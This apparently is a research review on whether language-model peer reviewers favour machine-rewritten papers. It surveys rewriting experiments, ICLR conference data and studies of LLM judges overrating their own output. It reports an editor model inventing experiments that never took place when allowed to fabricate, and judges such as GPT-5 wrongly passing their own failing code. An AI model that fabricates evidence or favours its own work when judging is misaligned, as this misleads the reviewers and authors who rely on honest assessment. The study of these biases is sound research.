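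Two reviewers can agree because both recognize good work or because they share the same biases. Real ICLR 2026 reviews offer some evidence on this. Baumann and colleagues took 8,015 papers that had at least one review that a detector classed as fully machine-written and at least one other review. They estimated that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average rating than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time using the human ratings and 71% of the time using the machine ratings. Part of that difference is expected, because most reviews were human and averages over more reviews are less noisy. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. Machine ratings therefore carry information about which papers a conference accepts, but they are not more accurate than human ratings just because they agree more closely with each other.

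Shared biases would make rewriting more effective. Averaging human reviewers' scores cancels out some of their differences in taste, but if the same phrasing appeals to every machine reviewer, adding more of them does not remove the advantage. The machine reviewers also raised similar points about different papers. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers were 37% more similar to one another than human reviews were, and Claude's were 18% more similar. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. An author could answer such standard questions in advance without knowing which model will review the paper.

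Some of this uniformity arose because the experiment gave every machine reviewer the same instructions. In the real ICLR reviews, where people presumably used many models and prompts, the fully machine-written reviews were only about 4% more similar to one another than the rest were.

### Papers that gained, stayed level or fell

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tested cosmetic editing on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by the main computational linguistics conferences. About a third were rejected papers. In each of ten rounds, Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, reviewed the paper and proposed edits. The same model, in a separate role, then checked that the edits were of a permitted type.

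In the strictest setting, the editor could rephrase, clarify or reorganize the text but could not make substantive changes. A looser setting adapted the instructions from Baumann and colleagues, omitting the parts that could lead to changes in content. A third setting allowed the editor to fabricate evidence. Hatzel and colleagues also had the model review the unedited papers ten times to see how much scores changed without editing. The table compares the overall score before and after ten rounds. The effect size is the average change, measured in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

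| Setting | Score fell | No change | Score rose | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28% | 45% | 27% | −0.03 |
| Adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 25% | 44% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Fabrication allowed | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.10 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |

The abstract of *Review Arcade* highlights that 36% of papers scored higher after cosmetic editing. Another 42% kept the same score, and 22% scored lower. But 27% of papers also scored higher without any editing, so chance alone would produce about three quarters of the increases. Compared with no editing, cosmetic editing led to nine more increases and six fewer decreases per 100 papers. The effect was larger for rejected papers (42% scored higher and 19% lower) than for accepted ones (33% higher and 24% lower).

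The reviewer, Qwen3.6-35B, gave 79% of papers at least two different scores when it reviewed each one three times with the prompt from this experiment. None of the six models that Hatzel and colleagues tested predicted human scores well. The closest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, missed the average human score by 0.65 points on a five-point scale even with its best prompt, while guessing 2.5 for every paper missed by 0.68. Authors who check a revision with a single new machine review will therefore often mistake random variation in the score for improvement.

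The instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues had no effect that met the study's strict standard of significance (p below 0.001). Hatzel and colleagues point out that the original instructions did not limit the rewriter to cosmetic edits and may have encouraged deeper changes. In the third setting, permission to fabricate produced a smaller effect than cosmetic editing did, which makes it less clear that deeper changes produced most of the 0.45-point gain. The editor mostly used that permission to describe experiments that never took place. Hatzel and colleagues suspect that such additions contradicted other parts of the paper, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing stronger evidence.

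The two studies also used different editors. One had GPT-5.4 rewrite the whole paper, and the other had a small open model make separate edits. The first setup probably produces better writing, and any material it invents may fit the rest of the paper better. Running both sets of instructions with the same editor and reviewer would show how much the instructions matter.

Hatzel and colleagues limited changes to content more tightly than Baumann and colleagues did, but not completely. The permitted edits included adding references and making simplifications that could remove information, and the same model proposed and checked the edits. Edits in the strictest setting also often reorganized the paper, which can make it much easier to follow, so some of the gain in that setting may have been deserved. Because one model did all the reviewing and editing, the experiment cannot show whether the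 edits would work on a different reviewer.

### Machine rewriting and machine authorship

These experiments support the claim that rewriting a paper with a language model can raise the scores it gets from language-model reviewers. The average effect is modest. It was 0.25 points in the polishing experiment, 0.45 points when the rewriter had seen a review and could add material, and small in the strictest setting of *Review Arcade*.

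A stronger claim is that machine authorship itself raises scores, so that a reviewer would score a machine-rewritten paper higher than one a human editor had improved just as much. None of the four experiments tested this directly, because none included a version rewritten by a human editor. Laurito and colleagues' human baseline is a partial substitute, since it estimates how much of the models' preference better writing could explain. It leaves 11 to 17 percentage points unexplained for abstracts, but that estimate depends on six people.

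Other results suggest that the kind of edit matters more than whether a model made it. In *Review Arcade*, the same model edited the papers in all three settings, and only cosmetic editing had a clear effect across the whole set. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4's rewrites gained more than GPT-5.1's, although both were machine-written. A fixed bonus for machine text would not produce these differences, but it could still exist alongside them, particularly if some settings replaced more of the original text than others. The rise with the share of polished text in Li and colleagues' experiment fits both explanations, because more polishing means more machine text and smoother prose.

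The first claim matters to authors even if the second is false. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", where people would have to pay for access to a good language model to avoid a disadvantage. At 25 cents a paper, the price is trivial. The greater burden would fall on authors who refuse to let a model rewrite their work, or who spend hours checking that it has not invented a result.

A direct test would have a professional editor and a language model revise the same papers under the same rules. Readers who did not know who had revised each version would confirm that the two made the same claims and were equally clear. Machine reviewers would then rate both versions and the original. If both revisions raised the scores equally, the reviewers would be rewarding better writing. If the language model's version raised them more, the reviewers would be rewarding something in its text that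 human readers do not value.

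## What conference records show

At ICLR, machine-assisted papers gain more than human papers do from having a reviewer who uses a language model. Sharma and colleagues argue that this extra gain arises mostly because machine-assisted reviews are lenient toward weak papers, whoever wrote them, and machine-assisted papers are more often weak. Their data support much of this explanation but don't rule out a small bonus for machine-written text.

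### The extra gain in the raw ratings

The study covers over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Accepted papers make up about 95% of the NeurIPS and ICML data, so most of the analysis uses ICLR's 74,414 pairs. The average ICLR ratings were as follows.

| | Human review | Machine-assisted review | Gain |
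|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Machine-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Both kinds of paper do better with a machine-assisted review, but the machine-assisted papers gain 0.38 points more. Research areas could distort this comparison, because some areas get higher ratings than others and may also use language models more. Sharma and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that allows each area its own level:

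rating = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *P* + *β*₂ × *R* + *β*₃ × *P* × *R* + area + error

*P* is 1 for a machine-assisted paper and 0 for a human one, and *R* is 1 for a machine-assisted review and 0 for a human one.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *β*₀ | Rating of a human paper by a human reviewer, in the reference area | 5.145 |
| *β*₁ | Difference for a machine-assisted paper when the review is human | −0.962 |
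| *β*₂ | Gain for a human paper when the review is machine-assisted | 0.253 |
| *β*₃ | Extra gain for a machine-assisted paper | 0.376 |

All four terms apply to a machine-assisted paper with a machine-assisted review, so its total gain from the change of reviewer is 0.253 + 0.376, or 0.629 points. The interaction effect, *β*₃, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.53, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Adjusting for research area hardly changed the raw difference of 0.38.

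Machine-assisted reviewers rated machine-assisted papers about 0.6 points below human ones, while human reviewers rated them almost a full point below. A positive *β*₃ therefore does not show that machine-assisted reviewers like machine-assisted papers. The same coefficient would appear if machine-assisted reviewers scored those papers more generously, if human reviewers marked papers down for sounding machine-written, or if machine-assisted reviewers were worse at telling weak papers from strong ones.

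### Comparing reviews of the same paper

The regression compares ratings of different papers, which may differ in ways that research area does not capture. But most ICLR papers have three or four reviews, and 10,945 had at least one human review and at least one machine-assisted review. For each of these papers, Sharma and colleagues subtracted the average human rating from the average machine-assisted rating. The difference averaged 0.340 for the 405 machine-assisted papers and 0.244 for the human-written papers.

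The extra gain thus fell from 0.376 to 0.096, with a p-value of 0.058. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only extra leniency toward machine-assisted papers. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.12.

Nearly all of the fall came from the machine-assisted papers. The gain for human papers was almost the same in both analyses (0.253 and 0.244), while the gain for machine-assisted papers dropped from 0.629 to 0.340. This suggests that the machine-assisted papers with machine-assisted reviews were better than the ones without. One possible reason is that a reviewer can reject an obviously careless, machine-written paper in a few lines and doesn't need a language model to do it.

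Sharma and colleagues then repeated the comparison among papers of similar quality. They set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper, used its rating to sort the papers into four bands, and compared the remaining reviews.

| Rating in the set-aside review | Machine-assisted papers | Human papers | Extra gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | 173 | 2,595 | 0.038 | 0.33 |
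| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | 0.082 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | −0.090 | 0.52 |
| 8 or higher | 29 | 1,287 | 0.369 | 0.14 |

The extra gain was not statistically significant in any band, or when the original regression was run on accepted ICLR papers alone (*β*₃ = 0.134, p = 0.30). Human reviewers rated accepted papers of both kinds nearly the same, 6.47 for human papers and 6.48 for machine-assisted ones.

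### How leniency can look like favoritism

An interaction effect can arise without any favoritism. Suppose, for example, that machine-assisted reviewers add 0.5 points to weak papers and nothing to strong ones, regardless of who wrote them, and that 60% of machine-assisted papers are weak, compared with 30% of human papers.

| | Share of weak papers | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-assisted papers | 60% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
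| Human papers | 30% | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |

The machine-assisted papers gain twice as much as the others, and a regression would show an interaction effect of 0.15. Separating the papers by quality removes this effect, because every weak paper gains 0.5 and every strong paper gains nothing. Comparing reviews of the same paper would not remove the effect.

The real figures are close to the invented ones. In the table of quality bands, 52% of the machine-assisted papers and 28% of the human papers fall in the lowest band. Machine-assisted reviews rated papers in that band 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, and the gap nearly vanished for better papers. Leniency of 0.45 points in the lowest band alone would give machine-assisted papers an extra gain of about 0.11. The measured extra gain was 0.096 when comparing reviews of the same paper, so leniency toward weak papers can account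 for all of it.

But leniency on this scale cannot account for the regression's 0.376. To produce that figure with the same shares of weak papers, machine-assisted reviewers would have to add about 1.5 points to each weak paper. One human rating is a poor measure of quality, so the true difference between the groups may be larger than the bands show, but probably not several times larger. More likely, most of the 0.376 came from comparing different papers.

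### Do machine-assisted reviews cause the leniency?

In an earlier study of ICLR 2024, *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) found similar leniency with a different detector. They ran GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews and estimated that language models had helped write at least 15.8% of them. For papers with at least one machine-assisted review and two human ones, they kept one human review as a reference and compared the machine-assisted rating with the other human rating.

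The machine-assisted rating was 0.14 points higher on average. When the reference reviewer had given the lowest possible rating, the gap was 0.45 points. The machine-assisted rating was higher in 53.4% of the pairs whose ratings differed, compared with the 50% expected without any leniency. The journal version by Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reports the same estimates.

These differences are small, but they can matter near the acceptance threshold. Russo Latona and colleagues compared papers that had one machine-assisted review with similar papers that had only human reviews. The matched papers had the same ratings on all but one review. When the shared ratings averaged between 5 and 6, the acceptance rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for papers with a machine-assisted review, from a base of 73.6%. The study did not examine whether people or machines wrote the papers, so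 it is evidence of leniency but not of favoritism toward machine-written papers. Sharma and colleagues' data include the same reviews, so the study is more a check on the detector than an independent replication.

Neither study shows that using a language model makes a reviewer more lenient. Reviewers choose whether to use one, and those who do may be busier, less expert or more generous to begin with. Random assignment can separate these explanations. At ICML 2026, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*) randomly assigned willing reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a rule that allowed limited help, such as polishing a review. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the average ratings differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale (confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

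That result is weaker evidence against leniency than it appears, because many reviewers ignored the rules. Pangram classed 48.2% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of those written under the looser rule, so the two groups' use of language models differed by only about 13 percentage points. Even if using a model raised a rating by 0.3 points, the group averages would differ by about 0.04, well inside the confidence interval. The looser rule also prohibited reviewers from asking a model to judge the paper, which is where leniency seems most likely to enter. The experiment shows that a ban made little difference to ratings, but it provides much less evidence about what happens when a language model helps to choose the rating.

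### Ratings from GPT-4o alone

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 papers, 60 of them machine-assisted, to see how a language model rates papers without a human involved. They avoided the newer GPT-5 because it had probably seen the real reviews in training. GPT-4o rated machine-assisted papers 2.248 points above the human average and human-written papers 1.623 points above it. The difference of 0.625 points is more than six times the 0.096 found for real machine-assisted reviews.

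GPT-4o rated almost every paper 6 or 7, and such a narrow range can produce this kind of difference by itself. Human reviewers gave human papers an average of 5.12 and machine-assisted papers an average of 4.15. A reviewer who gave every paper a 6.5 would therefore be 1.38 points more generous than the human reviewers to human papers, and 2.35 points more generous to machine-assisted papers. The extra 0.97 points is the gap between the human reviewers' two averages, so it would be the same for any other fixed rating.

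GPT-4o's figure of 0.625 is lower than that, so GPT-4o must have rated machine-assisted papers somewhat below human-written ones, by roughly 0.3 points if the human ratings in this sample resembled those in the full data. A reviewer that detected about a third of the difference humans saw, and gave no bonus for machine text, would produce the same result.

Accepted papers provide a better test because human reviewers rated the two kinds equally, so a fixed rating would produce an extra gain of almost exactly zero. In separate samples of 75 machine-assisted and 300 human papers, the extra gain was −0.038 at ICLR, 0.025 at NeurIPS and 0.015 at ICML. At this sample size, the ICLR figure has a margin of error of perhaps a quarter of a point, so a bonus as large as the 0.28-point gap in Li and colleagues' simulated conference would probably have shown up, but a smaller one could have been missed.

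Across all ICLR papers, human reviewers rated machine-assisted papers about 0.3 points lower on presentation and 0.36 lower on soundness, each scored from 1 to 4. GPT-4o's extra gain in the full ICLR 2025 sample was 0.29 for presentation but only 0.10 for soundness. Its scores seem to reflect much of the difference in soundness but almost none of the difference in presentation. GPT-4o may favor machine-like prose, or it may just give nearly every paper the same presentation score. On accepted ICLR papers, the extra gain for presentation was zero.

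Real machine-assisted reviews tracked human judgments of quality better than GPT-4o's ratings did. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers may lower the rating a model proposes, ask it to be more critical, or use it only to expand on their own criticisms. The conference records can't show which of these explains the difference.

GPT-4o was not always lenient. When Sharma and colleagues gave it the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide on each, it accepted 44, whereas the conference had accepted 107. Real area chairs whose summaries contained machine-like text were more likely than other chairs to accept papers with the same ratings, so they were evidently not just copying a model's decisions.

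### How strong is the evidence against favoritism?

A statistically insignificant result can mean that there is no effect or that the sample was too small to detect one. Three of the four quality bands contain fewer than 70 machine-assisted papers. The p-value for all 405 papers suggests a margin of error of about 0.2 points in the lowest band, 0.3 in the two middle bands and 0.45 in the highest. A bonus of 0.28 points would probably have been visible in the lowest band but could have gone undetected in the others.

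The result for accepted papers is weaker than it looks for the same reason. It depends on 164 pairs in which both the paper and the review were machine-assisted, and its confidence interval (−0.12 to 0.39) includes the 0.376 found for all papers. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same accepted paper, the extra gain was 0.121, slightly more than the 0.096 for all papers. It was not significant (p = 0.16), but there were only 94 machine-assisted papers. The extra gain should have shrunk toward zero among accepted papers if leniency toward weak papers were the whole explanation, but it did not.

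The estimates for the other conferences also suggest favoritism. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as null in the main text, but they report a significant interaction effect of 0.183 points on a six-point scale for NeurIPS 2025 in the appendix (p = 0.031). The estimates for NeurIPS 2024 (0.281 on a ten-point scale) and ICML 2025 (0.085 on a five-point scale) were positive but not significant.

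These three sets consist almost entirely of accepted papers, so they can be combined with the accepted papers from ICLR. If each estimate is divided by the spread of human ratings at its conference, and more precise estimates are given more weight, the average is about 0.16 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.12, or around 0.2 points on ICLR's scale.

The combined figure from this rough calculation means that the accepted papers do not clearly support a bonus of zero, but it does not prove that there is a bonus. The four estimates come from regressions that compare different papers, and at ICLR that method gave an answer four times as large as the one from comparing reviews of the same paper. The margin of error may also be too small, because several reviews can be of the same paper.

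When Sharma and colleagues ran the regression separately in each quality band, *β*₃ was about 0.1 for the weakest papers and about 0.5 for those in the middle, where it was significant. They attribute the overall effect mainly to the lower-quality papers, but that does not fit these estimates well. If leniency depended only on quality, and the bands separated papers well by quality, *β*₃ should have been close to zero in every band.

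There are two reasons to doubt the 0.5, however. First, comparing reviews of the same paper gave only 0.082 and −0.090 in the middle bands, so differences between papers may again explain the result. Second, the bands separate papers poorly by quality. Even in the lowest band, human reviewers rated machine-assisted papers about a point below human ones, and leniency can still produce a false interaction effect when quality differs within a band.

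Restricting the analysis to accepted papers creates a problem because acceptance depends partly on the ratings under study. A mediocre paper can get in when one of its reviewers happens to be generous. Machine-assisted papers start with lower ratings on average, so the ones that get in may have needed more of this luck. Final decisions also agreed with human reviews more often (77.7%) than with machine-assisted reviews (73.8%), which suggests that a generous human reviewer helped a paper's chances more than a generous machine-assisted one. If so, the human ratings of accepted machine-assisted papers are higher than the papers deserve, which makes the gap between machine-assisted and human ratings too small and could partly hide a real bonus.

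Detection errors also tend to hide an effect. The detector's word frequencies come from abstracts of computer science papers written before November 2023 and from machine paraphrases of them, yet Sharma and colleagues applied it to full papers and to reviews. The detector may miss careful editing and text from newer models, in which case many machine-assisted papers and reviews were classified as human-written.

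Suppose that 90% of the papers labelled machine-assisted were machine-assisted, but so were 20% of those labelled human, and that the same held for reviews. Labelling errors in papers and in reviews would each shrink the measured interaction effect to 70% of its size, so together they would reduce it to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its true value. The few machine-assisted papers that the detector caught may also be the ones whose authors edited the model's text least, so their low ratings may be weak evidence about papers whose authors used a language model with more care.

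The timing of the ratings has a smaller effect. The public records keep only the final rating, after reviewers have read one another's reviews and the authors' replies. Reviewers tend to move toward agreement then, which would shrink any difference between human and machine-assisted ratings. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate that 75% to 81% of reviews never changed, so these changes probably removed only a small part of any bonus.

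The records therefore make a large bonus unlikely, at least for the papers and reviews this detector can identify. They are compatible with no bonus and with a bonus of 0.1 or 0.2 points, which is close to what some of the rewriting experiments found.

### Pangram's analysis of ICLR 2026

More recently, the detection company Pangram ran its classifiers on all public submissions and reviews at ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that 15,899 reviews were fully machine-generated and that more than half showed some machine involvement. Among the papers, 61% were mostly human-written and 9% were more than half machine text. For papers, the software measured the share of text segments that it classed as machine-written. For reviews, it estimated how heavily a model had edited the text, on a five-step scale from fully human to fully generated.

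Emi found that papers containing more machine text received lower ratings on average, and that reviews showing more machine involvement came with higher ratings. Both trends agree with what Sharma and colleagues found in earlier years with a different detector.

Emi presents the first trend as the opposite of earlier findings that language models prefer their own output. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* went further and reported that machine reviews had "graded AI papers more harshly", by a whole point out of five. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and the chart shows the average of all reviews, human and machine together, for papers with different amounts of machine text, so it does not show how machine reviews rated machine-written papers.

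Most reviews were not fully machine-generated, so the pooled average mainly reflects the other reviewers' scores. Suppose machine reviewers write 21% of the reviews and score machine-written and human-written papers equally. If the other reviewers score machine-written papers 1.25 points lower, the pooled average for those papers is lower by 0.79 × 1.25, or about one point. The chart would look much the same even if machine reviewers scored machine-written papers modestly higher than human-written ones.

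The second trend is also harder to interpret than Emi suggests. According to Plagiarism Today, the average rating was roughly 4.1 in fully human reviews and 4.4 in fully generated ones. Emi concludes that reviewers were handing over their judgment to the model, because polishing a human opinion should not change the rating. That is plausible, but the chart compares different reviewers on different papers. Reviewers with little time, for example, might both give higher ratings and be more likely to use a language model.

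Pangram sells detectors, and Emi's post ends by urging conferences and publishers to use them, so Pangram's accuracy figures need outside support. For example, Emi reports no false alarms on ICLR and NeurIPS papers published before 2022, but acknowledges that some of those papers were in the classifier's training data.

Outside evidence for the accuracy of Pangram's labels on reviews is fairly good. Pangram did well in Saha and colleagues' test on reviews of known origin. Baumann and colleagues searched the comments that ICLR 2026 authors posted and found 58 that accused a specific reviewer of submitting a machine-generated review. Pangram had independently classed 50 of those reviews as fully machine-generated and only two as fully human. This check covers only reviews that were suspicious enough for an author to complain, and neither test covers Pangram's labels on papers.

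Pangram published its labels for papers and reviews, so researchers can combine the two. Oh and colleagues correlated the paper labels with average reviewer scores for 691 submissions, but like Emi, they pooled human and machine reviewers. A direct comparison would need separate average scores from human and machine reviewers for both human-written and machine-written papers, like the four averages in Sharma and colleagues' first table.

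A smaller score gap between human-written and machine-written papers under machine reviewers would not be enough to show favoritism, because score compression would also narrow the gap. But compression cannot reverse the gap, so if fully machine-generated reviews rated machine-written papers above human-written ones while human reviewers rated them lower, a bonus for machine-written text would be a much more likely explanation than compression.

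## Self-preference and familiar phrasing as the cause

One explanation for favoritism is that language-model reviewers prefer text that resembles their own. This argument has three premises: models rate their own output higher than it deserves, the trigger for this preference is common to machine-written text in general, and the preference persists when a model reads a whole paper and fills in a review form.

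The second premise is necessary because GPT-4o and Gemini also preferred the DeepSeek-drafted papers in Li and colleagues' simulated conference.

Researchers have proposed three mechanisms, which would affect different papers. In self-recognition, a model recognizes its own text and scores it higher, so only papers written by the reviewer's own model would benefit. In familiarity, a model gives higher scores to phrasing it can easily predict, so any machine-written paper could benefit. In declared authorship, a model responds to a statement of who the author is, so the reviewer has to see such a statement.

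### Do models overrate their own output?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used data from Chatbot Arena, a collection of questions with two models' answers and a human verdict on which is better. Eight models judged pairs that included one of their own answers. The bias score compares how often a judge agrees with people in two situations:

bias = P(judge agrees | people preferred the judge's answer) − P(judge agrees | people preferred the other answer)

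GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.520, is its bias score, where zero means no bias. Two open models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, also scored clearly above zero. The other five scored near zero, three of them below it.

An unbiased judge can also get a high bias score, though. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose its answer was better in 95% of them, and that people and an unbiased judge each pick the better answer 90% of the time, independently. When people choose the other answer, they are usually wrong, and the judge usually disagrees with them. The judge's bias score would be 0.54. Later work, including *Beyond the Surface* (2025), tries to separate self-preference from answer quality.

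Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by using tasks that a computer can mark. Twelve models wrote answers and code, then judged whether each output met a requirement, such as containing no commas or passing a certain test. When an output had failed a requirement, the study compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own output with how often it wrongly passed output from other developers' models. A ratio of 1 between these two rates means no self-preference.

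On coding problems, eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, but only 1.9% of those that other developers' code had failed, a ratio of about 20. Most of the other judges had ratios between 1 and 2. On writing instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above 1.

When Pombal and colleagues sorted the outputs into four groups by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in three of them. GPT-5's mistakes may be subtler than a weaker model's and so harder to catch, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the ratio. Another possible explanation is that a model that makes a mistake about what a problem requires when it writes the code will probably make the same mistake when it marks the code. It would then overrate its own work even without any preference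 for how the work is written.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured family preference, which extends self-preference to models from the same developer or lineage. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers to 194 prompts, and no model judged its own answers. To separate this preference from answer quality, the researchers compared how often the same family's answers won with a judge from that family and with the other judges. Answers won about 55% of comparisons with a judge from their own family and 48% with the others, counting ties as half. The difference averaged 6.7 percentage points and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 across families. Adding human verdicts on quality to the analysis did not reduce the difference.

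In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested newer models on single texts. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing quality of 90 texts by models from the same three developers on a ten-point scale. After allowing for each judge's severity and each writer's average quality, the GPT and Gemini judges scored their own families' texts higher than expected, by 0.34 and 0.55 points respectively. The Claude judge scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower than expected.

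In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) concluded that self-preference disappears under proper controls, but their judges did not read any machine-written prose. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them.

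Across all ten judges, models still rated their own selections 0.18 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.23) after Chae and colleagues controlled for severity and quality. The difference fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. A judge that uses such a narrow range of scores can appear to favor its own selections when those selections are weak.

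The gain was also not significant when the analysis kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. But the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of at least 0.4 points across judges. An average near zero can include some judges that favor their own selections and others that mark them down, as Popov's Claude judge did with its family's texts.

The most likely reason the results differ is that the judges read different kinds of material. The other 2026 studies used text or code that models had written, while Chae and colleagues gave every model the same sentences to choose from. Given a selection, a simple classifier could still identify which of the ten models had made it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Each model therefore chose sentences in a consistent way, but on average the judges that used the scale properly did not score their own selections higher.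 This suggests that self-preference, where it occurs, depends more on how something is written than on which ideas a model picks. The studies also used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Recognizing its own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then received pairs of summaries, one its own and one by a person or another model. One prompt asked which summary the model had written, and another asked which was better.

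GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The models in the study also preferred their own summaries, and differences in quality cannot fully explain this. If two unbiased models judged the same pairs of summaries in the same way, the shares of pairs in which each chose its own would add up to 100%. For every two models tested, the total was higher.

To test whether recognizing their own writing causes models to prefer it, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time, and their self-preference had also grown. Across the different trained versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different collections. Versions trained on unrelated properties, such as length or the number of vowels, fit the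 same line.

The experiment links recognition and preference but doesn't establish the cause, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. In both the training and the quality test, the models chose between two summaries, so training may have taught them to choose their own summary whatever the question. The results from the versions trained on length or vowels are consistent with a causal link, but also with a third factor that influences both answers.

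Recognition was weaker when a model was given only one summary, which is closer to how a reviewer reads a paper. GPT-4 was the only one of the three that could still tell authors apart to any useful degree, and it rarely identified any text as its own, including text it had written.

### Familiar phrasing

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity, which some detectors measure, combines these probabilities into one number:

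perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model assigned to token *i* given the tokens before it. Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a familiar phrase probabilities of 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. Their geometric mean is 0.4, so the perplexity is 1/0.4, or 2.5. If the four tokens of an unusual phrase have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.2 and the perplexity is 5. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model, because the model mostly generated tokens to which it assigned high probabilities.

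Wataoka and colleagues proposed that familiar phrasing explains self-preference. They sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the choices of six models with people's. Most of the models favored the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer, and four did so more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, these four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. On this account, a model favors its own text because it finds that text predictable, and it would favor equally predictable text by anyone else.

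However, the six models did not include GPT-4, which had the highest bias score, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexity values. They later found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Llama 3.

Awuni and colleagues found that familiarity is also related to judges' preference for text from their own model family. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 when the judge and writer shared a family and −1.38 when they did not, corresponding to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Controlling for predictability reduced the shared-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, though it remained statistically significant.

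Familiarity does not necessarily cause 61% of family preference. Awuni and colleagues point out that something else could make same-family text both more predictable and more highly rated, and that coefficients in this kind of model can change for purely mathematical reasons.

### Separating recognition from familiarity

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own output the same as equally predictable output from other sources. Pombal and colleagues tested this on nine open-weight judges. They sorted outputs into four groups by perplexity, but only the most predictable group contained enough of the judges' own outputs for a reliable result. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output. The table gives the self-preference ratio, where 1 again means no self-preference.

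| Task | Most predictable quarter | Own output, recognized | Own output, not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical advice | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Code | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |

For code, self-preference persisted in the most predictable quarter (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). It was tiny for medical advice and absent for writing instructions. The results for recognition also depend heavily on code, where judges were too generous to output they recognized and relatively strict with the rest. For writing instructions, the difference between recognized output and the rest could be due to chance. For medical advice, judges hardly favored their own answers even when they recognized them.

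These comparisons are evidence against familiarity as a complete explanation, but they are not conclusive. A quarter of all outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own work may still be more predictable than the rest of it. A favorable judgment could also lead to recognition, rather than the reverse, if a judge is more likely to identify code as its own when it judges the code correct.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that familiarity also explained only part of judges' preferences when they compared answers in two languages. Most models favored answers in English. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for judging, the difference in perplexity between two answers correlated with the judge's preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Some of the language preference remained when two answers were equally predictable.

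Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity as the cause, because a model's own choice of story elements should have been the most familiar to it but got no advantage. That argument is weaker, because every selection consisted of sentences from the same list, so a model may not have found its own selection any more predictable word by word. Their experiment is a better test of whether models reward familiar ideas than of whether they reward familiar phrasing.

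### Telling the judge who wrote it

A judge might also respond to a claim about who wrote a text. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by labeling each summary with its source and then swapping the labels. On one collection of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary falsely labeled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either one.

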